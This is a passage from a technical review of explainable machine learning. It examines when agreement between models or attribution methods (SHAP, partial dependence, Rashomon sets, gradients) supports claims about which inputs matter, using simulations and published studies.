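An error shows up as disagreement only if it affects some of the compared explanations and not others. What a comparison can reveal therefore depends on what the analyst varies:

| What the analyst compares | Errors that can show up | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Refits of one kind of model | Accidents of the random seed, and of the data sample if each refit uses a new one | Habits shared by all models of that kind |
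| Different model classes, such as a forest and a neural network | Habits of one class, such as the way it extrapolates | Flaws in the data, the inputs or the explanation method |
| Different explanation methods applied to one model | Dependence on one method's way of filling in missing inputs | Errors of the model itself |

Comparing different model classes can reveal extrapolation errors that comparing refits of the same model may miss. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, random forests depended on an irrelevant input away from the data because their trees had to extend leaves into regions without data. A forest refitted with a new seed extends its leaves in much the same way, so the two forests will probably agree on the same wrong curve. A linear regression fitted to that data would give an almost flat line for the irrelevant input, and the difference would alert the analyst. Comparing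 refits can partly reveal the problem for neural networks, because refitted networks differed from one another much more away from the data than near it.

*Performance is not enough* (2023) presents a linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network fitted to the same dataset. All four have an R² of 0.729 and a root mean squared error of 0.354, so there is no reason to prefer any of them for its accuracy. Their partial dependence plots differ, however. For example, the decision tree uses only x1, while x3 is more prominent in one of the other models.

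Different types of model can still rank inputs similarly. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) used SHAP to rank 22 inputs in four models of airline passengers' satisfaction. Boosted trees and a single decision tree shared the same top five inputs, in a different order. Only three of those five were also in the top five for both logistic regression and a support vector machine. The type of travel ranked second for the boosted trees and tenth for the logistic regression. With 500 passengers and one fit per model, part of this pattern may be chance, but agreement between two tree models should still count for less than agreement between two unrelated models.

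Salih and colleagues ranked ten inputs in four models of heart attacks, using 1,500 people from the UK Biobank. They report that the models agreed on the three most important inputs. But they rank body mass index third for the boosted trees and last for two other models, so the models can agree on at most the top two.

### How much should agreement raise belief?

Suppose an analyst fits four models and initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each model's explanation supports the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so one supporting explanation multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the models' errors are independent, four supporting explanations multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, and the probability of the claim rises to 81/82, or about 0.99. If the models share all their errors, the other three explanations add no evidence to the first,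 so the odds are 3 to 1 and the probability is 0.75.

Most real cases lie in between. Assume that, with some probability, a common factor gives every model the same result, and that otherwise their errors are independent:

| Chance of a common factor | Belief after 4 models agree | Belief after 20 models agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.77 |
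| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If there is a 10% chance that a common factor makes the models agree, agreement among 20 models is weaker evidence than agreement among four. Twenty models with independent errors would all support a true claim only 12% of the time, so a unanimous result suggests that their errors aren't independent. The exact figures depend on the assumed probabilities, but adding models can't remove an error that all of them share.

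### What the models share

Models fitted to the same data share any accidental patterns in it. This is why averaging over refits with DASH reduced the variation due to the data much less than the variation due to the model seed.

Resampling the data helps, but explanations can be stable across samples and still be wrong. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples of rows with replacement) from a synthetic dataset with 1,090 rows and 53 inputs. They fitted logistic regressions and selected the most important inputs by a global Shapley measure. The selections had a stability score of 0.81, above the 0.75 that counts as excellent, but they did not consistently contain the right inputs. Neither did those of a greedy selection method, which had a stability score of 0.88.

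A second dataset had only 14 inputs, and so more data per input. The Shapley selections were correct more often there, but their stability was only slightly higher, at 0.85. Both stability scores count as excellent, so an analyst who checked only stability would not have known that the selections from the first dataset were correct less often.

Models also share their inputs. Take the earlier factory whose cooling system draws power in response to the temperature exactly five minutes ago. Each minute's temperature is again 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, with a variance of 1. This time, however, the thermometer adds an independent error with a variance of 0.5 to every reading. The best possible forecast from the readings at lags 4, 5 and 6 is

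f = 0.24·lag 4 + 0.37·lag 5 + 0.24·lag 6

The neighbouring readings get weight because they help correct the error in the reading at lag 5. If all the variables are normally distributed, every flexible model will approach this formula as the amount of data grows. When all three readings are 1, marginal SHAP assigns 57% of the attribution to the wrong lags. The attributions are faithful to each model, stable across refits and the same for every model class, but they wrongly suggest that the response is spread over several minutes.

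The explanation method is a third factor the models can share. If the analyst applies marginal SHAP to every model, all the attributions depend on filling in missing inputs as if they were independent of the known ones. Conditional SHAP can also create agreement, because it splits credit equally between two identical inputs whichever one a model uses, so the agreement doesn't show which input matters.

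### The Bank of England staff experiment

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England's model review division published *Explainability in machine learning* on the Bank's staff blog. The post describes a simulation in which they knew the correct ranking of the inputs. They used two synthetic datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other. In both, the target was a weighted sum of inputs plus noise.

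They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They then explained each model with SHAP, partial dependence, permutation importance and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour around that input. They compared each ranking of inputs with the ranking by true coefficients and repeated the experiment 500 times.

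With independent inputs, the rank correlation with the truth was close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had a negative correlation. In many runs, inputs among the three most important dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

The median absolute correlation between inputs in Cickovic and Serafino's dataset was only about 0.20, so they conclude that even mild correlation makes these methods unreliable. The dataset also contained some stronger correlations, which may have caused most of the unreliability. If every pair of inputs had a correlation of exactly 0.2, the other 49 inputs together would predict only 18% of an input's variance, so a model could still separate that input from the others fairly easily.

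The post does not separate errors in the fitted models from errors in the explanation methods. A forest may give too much weight to the wrong one of two correlated inputs, and SHAP may then describe that forest correctly. The linear regression could help separate these errors. For a linear model, SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance all rank inputs of equal variance by coefficient size, even when the inputs are correlated, so a poor ranking would point to badly estimated coefficients. But the post's discussion gives only one range of medians for all 16 combinations of model and method.

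The post also doesn't report whether the four models agreed. Comparing them would have warned the analyst if they disagreed whenever they were wrong, but would have given false confidence if they agreed on wrong rankings. The published correlations with the truth fit both possibilities, because two rankings that each have a correlation of 0.8 with the truth can have any correlation between 0.28 and 1 with each other.

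Geometry makes disagreement more informative than agreement. If two rankings have a rank correlation of r with each other, they can't both have a correlation with the truth above

√((1 + r)/2)

For r = 0.2, the upper limit is 0.77, so at least one ranking must be noticeably wrong. For r = 1, the upper limit is 1, but there is no lower limit, so two identical rankings may both be perfect or both have a correlation of only 0.3 with the truth.

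### What does an average of SHAP values explain?

Instead of checking whether models agree, an analyst can average their attributions, as Caraker and colleagues do in DASH. For marginal SHAP, the average has an exact meaning. Let F be the average of M models:

F(x) = (1/M) · Σ f_m(x), summed over the models m

If the analyst uses the same background sample for every model, each coalition's value for F is the average of its values for the separate models:

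v_F(S) = (1/M) · Σ v_m(S)

This holds because the value function only averages predictions, and the order in which one takes averages doesn't matter. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of differences between coalition values, with weights that are the same for every model. Therefore

φ(j) for F = (1/M) · Σ φ(j) for f_m

Averaging the signed attributions of several models gives exactly the explanation of the averaged model. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) credit this result to Shaikhina and colleagues in *Partial Order in Chaos*. The same argument applies to PDPs because they are also averages of predictions.

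If a classifier's attributions explain log-odds, averaging them across models explains a model that averages log-odds, not one that averages probabilities. For two models that predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.75, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.70.

#### Why mean absolute values don't average in the same way

The result fails for mean absolute SHAP values, which most importance charts show. Let x2 be almost an exact copy of x1, let x3 be independent of both, and let all three be standard normal. Two models with nearly identical predictions are

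f = 2·x1 − x2 + x3

g = −x1 + 2·x2 + x3

Their average is 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + x3. The mean absolute SHAP values are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model f | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Model g | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two rows above | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Averaged model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The attributions of x1 have opposite signs in the two models and largely cancel in the averaged model. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation, so x1 and x2 look three times as important as they are in the averaged model and rank above x3 instead of below it. To explain the averaged model, an analyst should average the signed attributions for each case before taking absolute values.

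#### When only one of the models is in use

An averaged explanation can mislead someone who deploys only one of the models. Suppose x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, and a bank has two equally accurate models, f = x1 and g = x2, but scores its customers with f alone. For a customer at (0.2, 1), the score is 0.2 and marginal SHAP attributes all of it to x1. The averaged attributions are 0.1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. They add up to 0.6 instead of 0.2, and most of that is attributed to x2, which doesn't affect the score.

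If the bank instead scores customers with the average of the two models, 0.1 and 0.5 are the correct attributions. The more stable explanation is then also faithful to the deployed model, but each prediction requires running several models.

Averaging also does not remove extrapolation errors that the models share. If every forest predicts too high a value in a region with no data, their average will be too high there as well.

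### Claims that hold for every good model

A stricter test than averaging a few models is to accept only claims that hold for every model in the Rashomon set, the set of all models with nearly optimal accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes this for global importance. It measures a model's reliance on an input by permutation importance and defines model class reliance as the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set.

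The family w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 from the discussion of refitting shows what this range can reveal. The true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the Rashomon set contains every model within 0.005 of the lowest mean squared error. When the analyst shuffles inputs, the error rises by these amounts:

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Shuffling x1 alone | Shuffling x1 and x2 together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 to 1.99 | 1.99 |
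| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.61 | 1.50 |

At a correlation of 0.99, a good model may ignore x1 or rely on it completely, so the data don't support any claim about x1 alone. But every model in the set relies on the correlated pair to the same degree. At a correlation of 0.5, every good model must also use x1. The test can therefore show that a group of inputs is important even when it can't determine the importance of each member. Because it shuffles inputs, it still depends on input combinations outside the data distribution.

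#### Rankings with gaps

Laberge and colleagues apply the same principle to attributions for single predictions. They rank one input above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does so. If the models disagree, the pair stays unranked, so the result is a partial order. They prove that any relation in it also appears in rankings based on averaged attributions or averaged ranks. The partial order therefore ranks fewer pairs than those rankings but never contradicts them.

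Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on 1,000 cases in which x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.75 and play identical roles in the target, x3 has a smaller effect, and x4 has none. They then explained the prediction at a point where all four inputs are equal. The attributions of the averaged network were 3.90 for x1, 4.65 for x2, 2.23 for x3 and −0.15 for x4. Four of the five networks ranked x2 above x1, although the truth is a tie. The fifth did not, and it had the second-lowest test error, so there was no reason to discount it. All five ranked x1 and x2 above x3, and x3 above x4, so the partial order keeps only those relations.

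A four-to-one majority among five refits is weak evidence that the order of x1 and x2 is real. If each refit ranked them by a coin toss, at least four would agree 37.5% of the time. All five would agree about 6% of the time, so among 20 tied pairs an analyst should expect about one unanimous but meaningless order. Even when a few refits all agree, further refits could occasionally reverse the order. To rule out a reversal rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, an analyst needs 29 independent refits that all give the same order.

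Analysts don't have to rely on a sample of refits for additive regression, kernel ridge regression (a smooth nonlinear method) or random forests, because Laberge and colleagues give methods for these model classes. For most other classes, researchers have to sample models and keep the accurate ones, which can miss accurate models whose explanations disagree with the rest.

The result also depends on how much extra error the analyst tolerates. With true weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.99, a margin of 0.005 allows models that rank either input first. A margin of 0.0005 restricts w to between 0.54 and 0.86, so every remaining model ranks x1 first. But estimating w that precisely takes about 1,500 training cases at the noise variance of 0.2 used earlier. With fewer cases, the models within the narrower margin may exclude the true weights.

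Donnelly and colleagues (2023) account for this sampling error with their Rashomon importance distribution. They draw many bootstrap samples, find the set of good models for each, and record how an input's importance varies across all of them. The resulting distribution reflects both the variation among good models and the way the set of good models changes from sample to sample.

#### Rashomon partial dependence profiles

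Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025), in *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, averaged the PDPs of all models whose error was at most 5% above the lowest. They resampled these models with replacement to compute an interval for the average curve. On each of 35 regression datasets, they trained up to about 20 models with an automated tool and checked how much of the best model's PDP lay inside this interval. On six datasets, only the best model met the 5% limit. On 15 of the other 29, the interval covered less than 70% of the best model's curve.

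Cavus and colleagues interpret low coverage as a sign that a single model's explanation is limited. Coverage tended to be lower when a larger share of the models was in the Rashomon set (rank correlation −0.53), which they attribute to greater diversity among the models.

The interval's construction could produce the same pattern. The interval describes uncertainty about the average curve, not the spread of the individual curves, so it narrows as the number of models grows. With two or three models, a 95% interval runs from the lowest curve to the highest, so it always contains the best model's curve. In the seven datasets listed with two or three models, coverage was between 96% and 100%. With 16 models, the interval extends only about half a standard deviation to either side of the average. If the curves are roughly normally distributed, an ordinary model's curve would then fall inside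 it only about 40% of the time.

The best model may therefore be typical even when coverage is low, and the interval can be narrow even though the models disagree. An analyst can see how far they agree by plotting all the individual curves or the range that contains most of them.

### When explanation methods disagree

Many analysts also compare several explanation methods on the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always compare methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular, text and image data.

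For a neural network trained on seven inputs from the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation for several of the cases. For news articles, most pairs had fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in common at the same rank. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

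Disagreement of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that a method is wrong. For the model 3·x1 + x2 with inputs that average zero, the gradient at (0.1, 2) is 3 for x1 and 1 for x2, while marginal SHAP gives 0.3 and 2. The gradient ranks x1 first because a small change in x1 has the larger effect, while SHAP ranks x2 first because x2 is far from its average. Methods that calculate similar quantities tend to agree whether or not the model is right. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs agreed much less with each other.

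Marginal SHAP, partial dependence and permutation importance all replace input values without regard to correlation, so a result common to all three may come from the same predictions for input combinations absent from the data. Agreement between partial dependence and ALE, which stays close to real cases, is better evidence that extrapolation hasn't distorted the curve.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people to choose between conflicting explanations. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method had better theory behind it or was more recent, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. If an analyst keeps whichever explanation fits her intuition, the fit is no longer evidence that her intuition is right.

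#### Two studies of weather models

*Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) compared explanation methods on models that predict tornadoes, hail, severe wind and freezing roads. On average, two methods had six of their top ten inputs in common but gave only two or three of them the same rank, even counting neighbouring ranks as equal. Curves showing the effect of an input agreed much better wherever there were enough data. The PDP agreed less with the other curves, especially for the severe-weather models, whose inputs were more strongly correlated.

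In the hail model, radar reflectivity 3 to 5 kilometres up had a median rank of first, though some methods ranked it near the bottom. The model had learned that higher reflectivity makes hail less likely, the opposite of the trend in the data, because it used this input to correct the effects of other inputs correlated with it. The input was important to that model, but an equally good model could omit it.

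*Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2* (2022) removed many correlated inputs from its models. The severe-weather models went from 113 inputs to about 30 or fewer, and the road model from 30 to 11, with little change in accuracy. The spread in the ranks that different explanation methods gave the inputs fell by a factor of two to three for three of the models and about ten for the hail model. Part of the drop is automatic, because a shorter list has fewer possible ranks.

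However, the most important inputs also changed. For tornadoes and severe wind, the original models relied mainly on low-level atmospheric conditions, while the reduced models relied more on conditions higher up. Removing correlated inputs made it easier to identify what each model used, but didn't show which model's explanation described storms better. A meteorologist who saw only the reduced model would find the explanation methods in closer agreement and could easily take that agreement as confirmation of the model's explanation.

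### Which claims does agreement support?

Agreement supports a claim to the extent that the compared explanations would have differed if the claim were false:

| Claim | Evidence from agreement |
|---|---|
| The order of two inputs is not an accident of training | Strong, if a few dozen independent refits all give that order |
| The shape of a curve does not come from extrapolation | Moderate, if model classes that extrapolate differently agree and the ALE curve matches the PDP |
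| A group of correlated inputs carries information about the target | Strong, if every accurate model relies on the group and the result holds in new data |
| One input in the group affects the outcome more than another | Weak, because all the models share the same correlated and imperfectly measured inputs |
| Changing an input would change the outcome | Weak, because every model can reflect the same hidden cause |

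For the last two claims, new information helps more than another model. In the factory with the inaccurate thermometer, a fifth or sixth model class would give the same three weights. With a better thermometer, the fitted models would put the weight on lag 5, and deliberately changing the temperature at random times would show the five-minute delay directly.

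## Do the findings carry over to neural networks?

Most of the findings carry over to neural networks, but not always for the same reasons. Off-support inputs and the choice of filling-in rule affect networks as well as forests, because partial dependence and marginal SHAP work the same way for any model. First-mover bias doesn't carry over, because it comes from adding trees one at a time, while a network adjusts all its weights together. Refitting can still change a network's explanation, because training starts from random weights.

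### The filling-in rule is still a choice

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe an example by Mamalakis and colleagues (2023), who trained a network to predict global mean temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP for deep networks both compare a map with a baseline. With a baseline of zero degrees everywhere, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 degrees rather than 0, and they covered the tropics and subtropics. With the average map of 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, the attributions for the same network explained why 2022 was warmer than that period, and land and mid-latitude oceans stood out.

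Gradients need no baseline, but they also have an off-support problem. A gradient measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, and when inputs are correlated, even a small change of this kind can lead away from the data. This is why the gradient methods in the July 2026 study of lagged inputs, like KernelSHAP, assigned credit to a redundant lag.

The filling-in rule can be hard to notice in a longer calculation. NObSP, which Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) designed for neural networks, splits a prediction into one curve per input and a remainder for interactions. To find the curve for x1, it runs the network on a copy of the data that keeps x1 and replaces every other input with a baseline value, such as zero. It then uses a projection to avoid counting the same internal response twice.

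Caicedo and colleagues state that NObSP avoids the extrapolation of partial dependence plots, but if x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.95, the row (2, 0) is as unrealistic in NObSP as in a PDP. The projection corrects for overlap between the network's responses, but it can't correct a response to an input that was absent from the training data. On a synthetic benchmark with known curves, NObSP scored 0.989 for reproducing them, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients. That is a good result, but the baseline still matters when inputs are correlated.

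### How starting weights affect attributions

A model with two weights shows how random initialization can decide an explanation. Let the target be 3·x1, let x2 be an exact copy of x1, and train

f = w1·x1 + w2·x2

by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The two inputs always have the same value, so both weights receive the same change at every step. Their sum approaches 3, but the difference between them stays where it started:

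| Starting weights | Final weights | Marginal SHAP at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.4 | 2.1, 0.9 | 2.1, 0.9 |
| −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Both models predict the target perfectly, and they rank the inputs in opposite orders.

If the correlation is 0.99 instead of 1, training does correct the difference, but 199 times more slowly than the sum. By the time it has removed 99% of the error in the sum, about 98% of the error in the difference remains. Analysts often stop training when predictions stop improving, and at that point the attributions still largely reflect the starting weights.

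Networks with hidden layers don't follow such a simple rule. Caraker and colleagues argue that standard ways of choosing the starting weights treat all inputs alike, so any member of a correlated group could end up with the most credit. They give no general formula for how much more credit that input gets than the others, because the amount depends on the architecture.

### The perceptron test of May 2026

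Caraker and colleagues tested this on the Breast Cancer data, whose 30 inputs form 435 pairs. They trained 20 multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and ranked the inputs with KernelSHAP. The flip rate was above 10% in 380 pairs (87%), compared with 162 pairs (37%) for boosted trees on the same data.

To measure KernelSHAP's sampling noise separately, they kept one perceptron fixed and explained it 20 times with different background rows:

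| What varied | Unstable pairs | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| The network (20 perceptrons) | 380 (87%) | 28% |
| The background sample (50 rows) | 47 (11%) | 3% |
| The background sample (200 rows) | 18 (4%) | 2% |

Sampling noise therefore explains only a small part of the instability. For the largest perimeter and largest area measurements, it caused no flips, while the 20 perceptrons had a flip rate of 40%.

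The comparison with trees is harder to interpret. The trees' 37% fell to 23% when the split between training and test data stayed fixed. There is no matching figure for the perceptrons, so their 87% may include the effects of using different training rows and explaining different cases. The tree result also came from a different explainer, TreeSHAP.

The test also doesn't show that correlation caused most of the flips. Only 21 pairs in these data have a correlation above 0.9, so at least 359 of the 380 unstable pairs have a weaker one. The flip rate for perimeter and area was 40% for the perceptrons and 48% for the trees, but with 20 refits the difference could easily be chance. The result is good evidence that rankings from small networks can change a lot between training runs, but weak evidence that correlated inputs cause more trouble for networks than for trees.

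### Correlated maps with known attributions

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation between inputs and knew the correct attributions. Their inputs imitate maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells. Each cell has its own randomly generated curve, and the height of the curve at the cell's value is the cell's contribution to the target. The target is the sum of these contributions, so each cell's correct attribution is its own contribution.

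They started with correlations from real temperature data and strengthened them in steps, which gave nine levels. At each level they generated datasets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 maps, and trained ten networks on each dataset with different starting weights, for a total of 360 networks. They explained 100 validation maps with SHAP and with input × gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient. Then they calculated the correlation between each attribution map and the correct one.

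Stronger correlation between the cells did not lower the average agreement with the correct maps. With 1,000 training maps, the average rose at first, and Krell and colleagues suspect that correlation made the target easier to learn. However, the agreement varied increasingly between cases and networks, and this variation rose sharply at the sixth level. With a million training maps, the attributions were close to correct at every level.

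The sixth level is hard to translate into a warning threshold for other data because the paper's description of how the correlations were strengthened can be read in two ways. At that level, two cells that started out uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.6 under one reading and 0.94 under the other. Forecasting datasets are also usually much smaller than the paper's million maps. Ten years of daily data give about 3,650 rows, and neighbouring rows repeat much of the same information.

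#### Did SHAP fail, or did the networks differ?

Krell and colleagues conclude that the spread comes mainly from networks learning different functions, not from SHAP describing them badly. One piece of evidence is that faithfulness scores, which measure how well attributions predict the change in output when cells get new values, hardly fell as correlation rose.

They also compared two ways of explaining blocks of neighbouring cells with SHAP, either treating each block as a single input or adding up the SHAP values of its cells. The results were nearly identical, and they take this as a sign that correlation had not distorted the values for single cells.

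This second comparison can't support that conclusion. The two results are equal for an additive function, however strongly the cells are correlated. They are also equal if the function contains interactions between at most two cells, because both calculations give a block half of each interaction between one of its cells and an outside cell. The results can differ only if three or more cells interact jointly.

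The additive target is also an unusually easy test for SHAP, because a network that closely approximates an additive function shows little of the off-support problem. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, Krell and others found that explanations changed greatly with the size of the groups and could describe the model's behaviour in opposite ways.

Grouping did help with the disagreement between networks. Agreement with the correct maps rose substantially when the blocks grew from single cells to two-by-two squares. Much of the disagreement was therefore over which of several neighbouring cells to credit. Adjacent cells in a map resemble adjacent lags in a series, so the result fits the case for grouping lags, although the experiment used only maps.

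#### Agreement between networks as a warning sign

The ten networks agreed more closely on the maps where their attributions were closer to the truth. Krell and colleagues suggest that analysts could use this agreement as a stand-in for accuracy when they don't know the correct attributions.

Under a simple model, the correlation between two networks' attribution maps can be used to estimate how accurate the maps are. The model assumes that each map is the correct map plus an error, and that the errors are independent and equally large. If each map has a correlation of c with the correct map, the two maps have a correlation of c² with each other. A correlation of 0.64 between the two maps therefore implies that each has a correlation of 0.8 with the correct map.

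Shared errors break this rule, as in the factory with the inaccurate thermometer. Such errors were unlikely in the simulation because the targets contained no noise and the networks received every relevant input without measurement error.

There is still no direct evidence on refitted networks with lagged inputs. Caraker and colleagues tested boosted trees on inputs derived from autocorrelated series, such as current values and their rolling means, and found that 8 of 30 pairs from the same series were unstable.

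### A system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues used a target with interactions. Their test system, Lorenz-63, is a simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10·(y − x)

dy/dt = x·(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = x·y − (8/3)·z

They trained a network to predict the three variables 0.25 time units ahead from their current values, and its R² was 0.9999. Because the equations are known, they could also calculate how the true forecast responds to a small change in each input without the network.

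They used these true responses to build a reference for each family of explanation methods. For saliency, the reference is the response itself. For input × gradient, it is the response multiplied by the input's value. For SHAP and integrated gradients, it is the response averaged along a straight line from the mean state and multiplied by the distance from that state. They also compared the input × gradient reference with three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the prediction among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the inputs.

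| Agreement with the references | Matching reference | Reference for another family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct signs | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |
| Correlation of magnitudes | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The range for matching magnitudes excludes one version of relevance propagation, which ignores negative contributions and did worse. The other methods mostly worked well for the question each is meant to answer and poorly for the other questions.

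#### Accurate forecasts with inaccurate slopes

The system circles in one of two lobes for a while, then crosses to the other. Small differences stay small within a lobe and grow quickly in the region between the lobes. The network's forecasts were more accurate where differences stayed small, but six of the seven methods gave attributions that were further from their references there.

Higgs and colleagues' explanation for this is that where errors don't grow, a network can respond to its inputs in the wrong way and still forecast well. The shape of the data may add to the problem. The system's states lie close to a thin, butterfly-shaped surface, so the training data contain little information about how the forecast should change when changing one variable moves the state off that surface.

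Part of the pattern may come from the measure of mismatch, which was one minus the cosine of the angle between the network's attributions and the reference. If the true slopes for two inputs are 1 and 0 and the network's are 1 and 0.5, the mismatch is 0.11. If the true slopes are 5 and 0 and the network's are 5 and 0.5, the error in the second slope is the same but the mismatch is only 0.005. Slopes tend to be larger between the lobes, so a smaller angle there doesn't prove that the network learned them more precisely.

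The main point holds despite this objection, because the attributions were not accurate everywhere even with an R² of 0.9999. The experiment used a single network, so it doesn't show how the attributions would change if the network were refitted.

The review by Higgs and colleagues reports mixed results from checks of this kind on large weather models. For the cyclone Xynthia, Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that a neural network and a physics-based model were sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. Tian and colleagues (2026) found that another network, GraphCast, overestimated sensitivity to moisture about tenfold and lacked the upstream pattern that physics predicts.

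### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies to a single network, even if its inputs are independent. It concerns attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, for an additive model, the attribution of an input depends only on that input's own term.

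Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the prediction would change near x, for example whether the prediction would rise or fall if an applicant's credit score were higher.

One input is enough to see the problem. Take two models,

f(x) = x

g(x) = the smaller of 3·x and 2 − x

and explain the prediction at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. Both models predict 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline, so completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both cases. Yet a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Linearity extends the example to more inputs, because adding the same function of x2 to both models leaves the attribution of x1 unchanged.

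Any rule that maps the attribution to "rising" or "falling" has the same input for f and g, so it outputs "rising" with the same probability q for both. It is correct with probability q for f and 1 − q for g, which add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss. The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours near x that a sufficiently rich class of models can contain. No rule based only on such attributions can guarantee a better total for all models in the class.

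Two models can also have different attributions at an input even if they behave identically near it. If a third model equals f for all x above 0.5 but predicts −4 at the baseline, its attribution at x = 1 is 5 instead of 1, entirely because the two models differ far from x = 1.

These mistakes can affect practical conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, but a value near zero doesn't generally imply that.

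#### What it leaves open

The theorem applies only to model classes flexible enough that a model's slope can change between the baseline and the input x. ReLU networks meet this condition because they can represent any continuous piecewise linear function. Linear models do not meet it, and the sign of a feature's coefficient can be recovered from its attribution if the feature's value differs from its baseline.

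It is also a worst-case result. Training might rarely produce a pair like f and g, in which case attributions could still be informative about typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues address this with a calculation for randomly chosen polynomial models and with experiments on eight standard datasets. They report that the methods can also fail on average.

Later papers sometimes describe the theorem incorrectly. Caraker and colleagues write that it proves completeness and linearity can't coexist, but marginal SHAP satisfies both. Their own impossibility argument is about rankings that must hold for every refit, while the theorem is about what a user can infer about one model.

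The theorem only partly covers conditional SHAP, which isn't linear in the required sense when inputs are correlated, because it attributes part of the output to x2 even for the model f = x1. Conditional SHAP still has the same limitation, because it is complete and gives f and g the same attribution when there is only one input. A partial dependence plot would distinguish f from g because it shows a whole curve instead of one number, although averaging can hide a slope when inputs interact.

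For a very small change in one input, the gradient gives the right answer. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with different values of the input, which directly answers the applicant's question about the model. If the input is correlated with others, the analyst still has to decide whether to hold those others fixed, and some of the combinations may again be off-support.

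### Language models

The same problem of filling in missing inputs arises when an analyst applies SHAP to words. The analyst has to delete or replace each word treated as missing, and the choice affects the meaning of the words that remain. Deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a normal word with the opposite meaning, while replacing "not" with a random word may produce nonsense.

Evidence on refits is more limited. Caraker and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, but they measured how much attention each token (a word or part of a word) received, averaged over the model's layers. They then checked whether neighbouring tokens kept the same order in different versions of the model:

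| How the versions differed | Number of versions | Unstable pairs | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the attention weights | 10 | 88% | 0.637 |
| Fine-tuning for one pass through the data | 5 | 14.5% | 0.956 |
| Fine-tuning for three passes | 5 | 14.5% | 0.965 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on 2,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. It is the more relevant test because it is what practitioners do. The noise was much larger than the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights.

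Caraker and colleagues say the noisy versions represent the full Rashomon set, but that set includes only models nearly as accurate as the original. They don't report the noisy versions' accuracy, so the 88% may partly reflect models that the noise made too inaccurate to belong to the set.

The 14.5% is also uncertain, because with only five versions, a single exception is 20% and puts a pair above the 10% threshold. The test might also understate how much models trained from scratch vary, because all five versions started from the same pre-trained weights.

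They warn that attention weights are not SHAP values and that groups of correlated inputs have no clear counterpart among token positions. They call the result preliminary and don't claim that their theorem covers it. The test shows that one measure of token importance can change between training runs, but it doesn't measure how often SHAP explanations of language models change.

### Removing parts of a network

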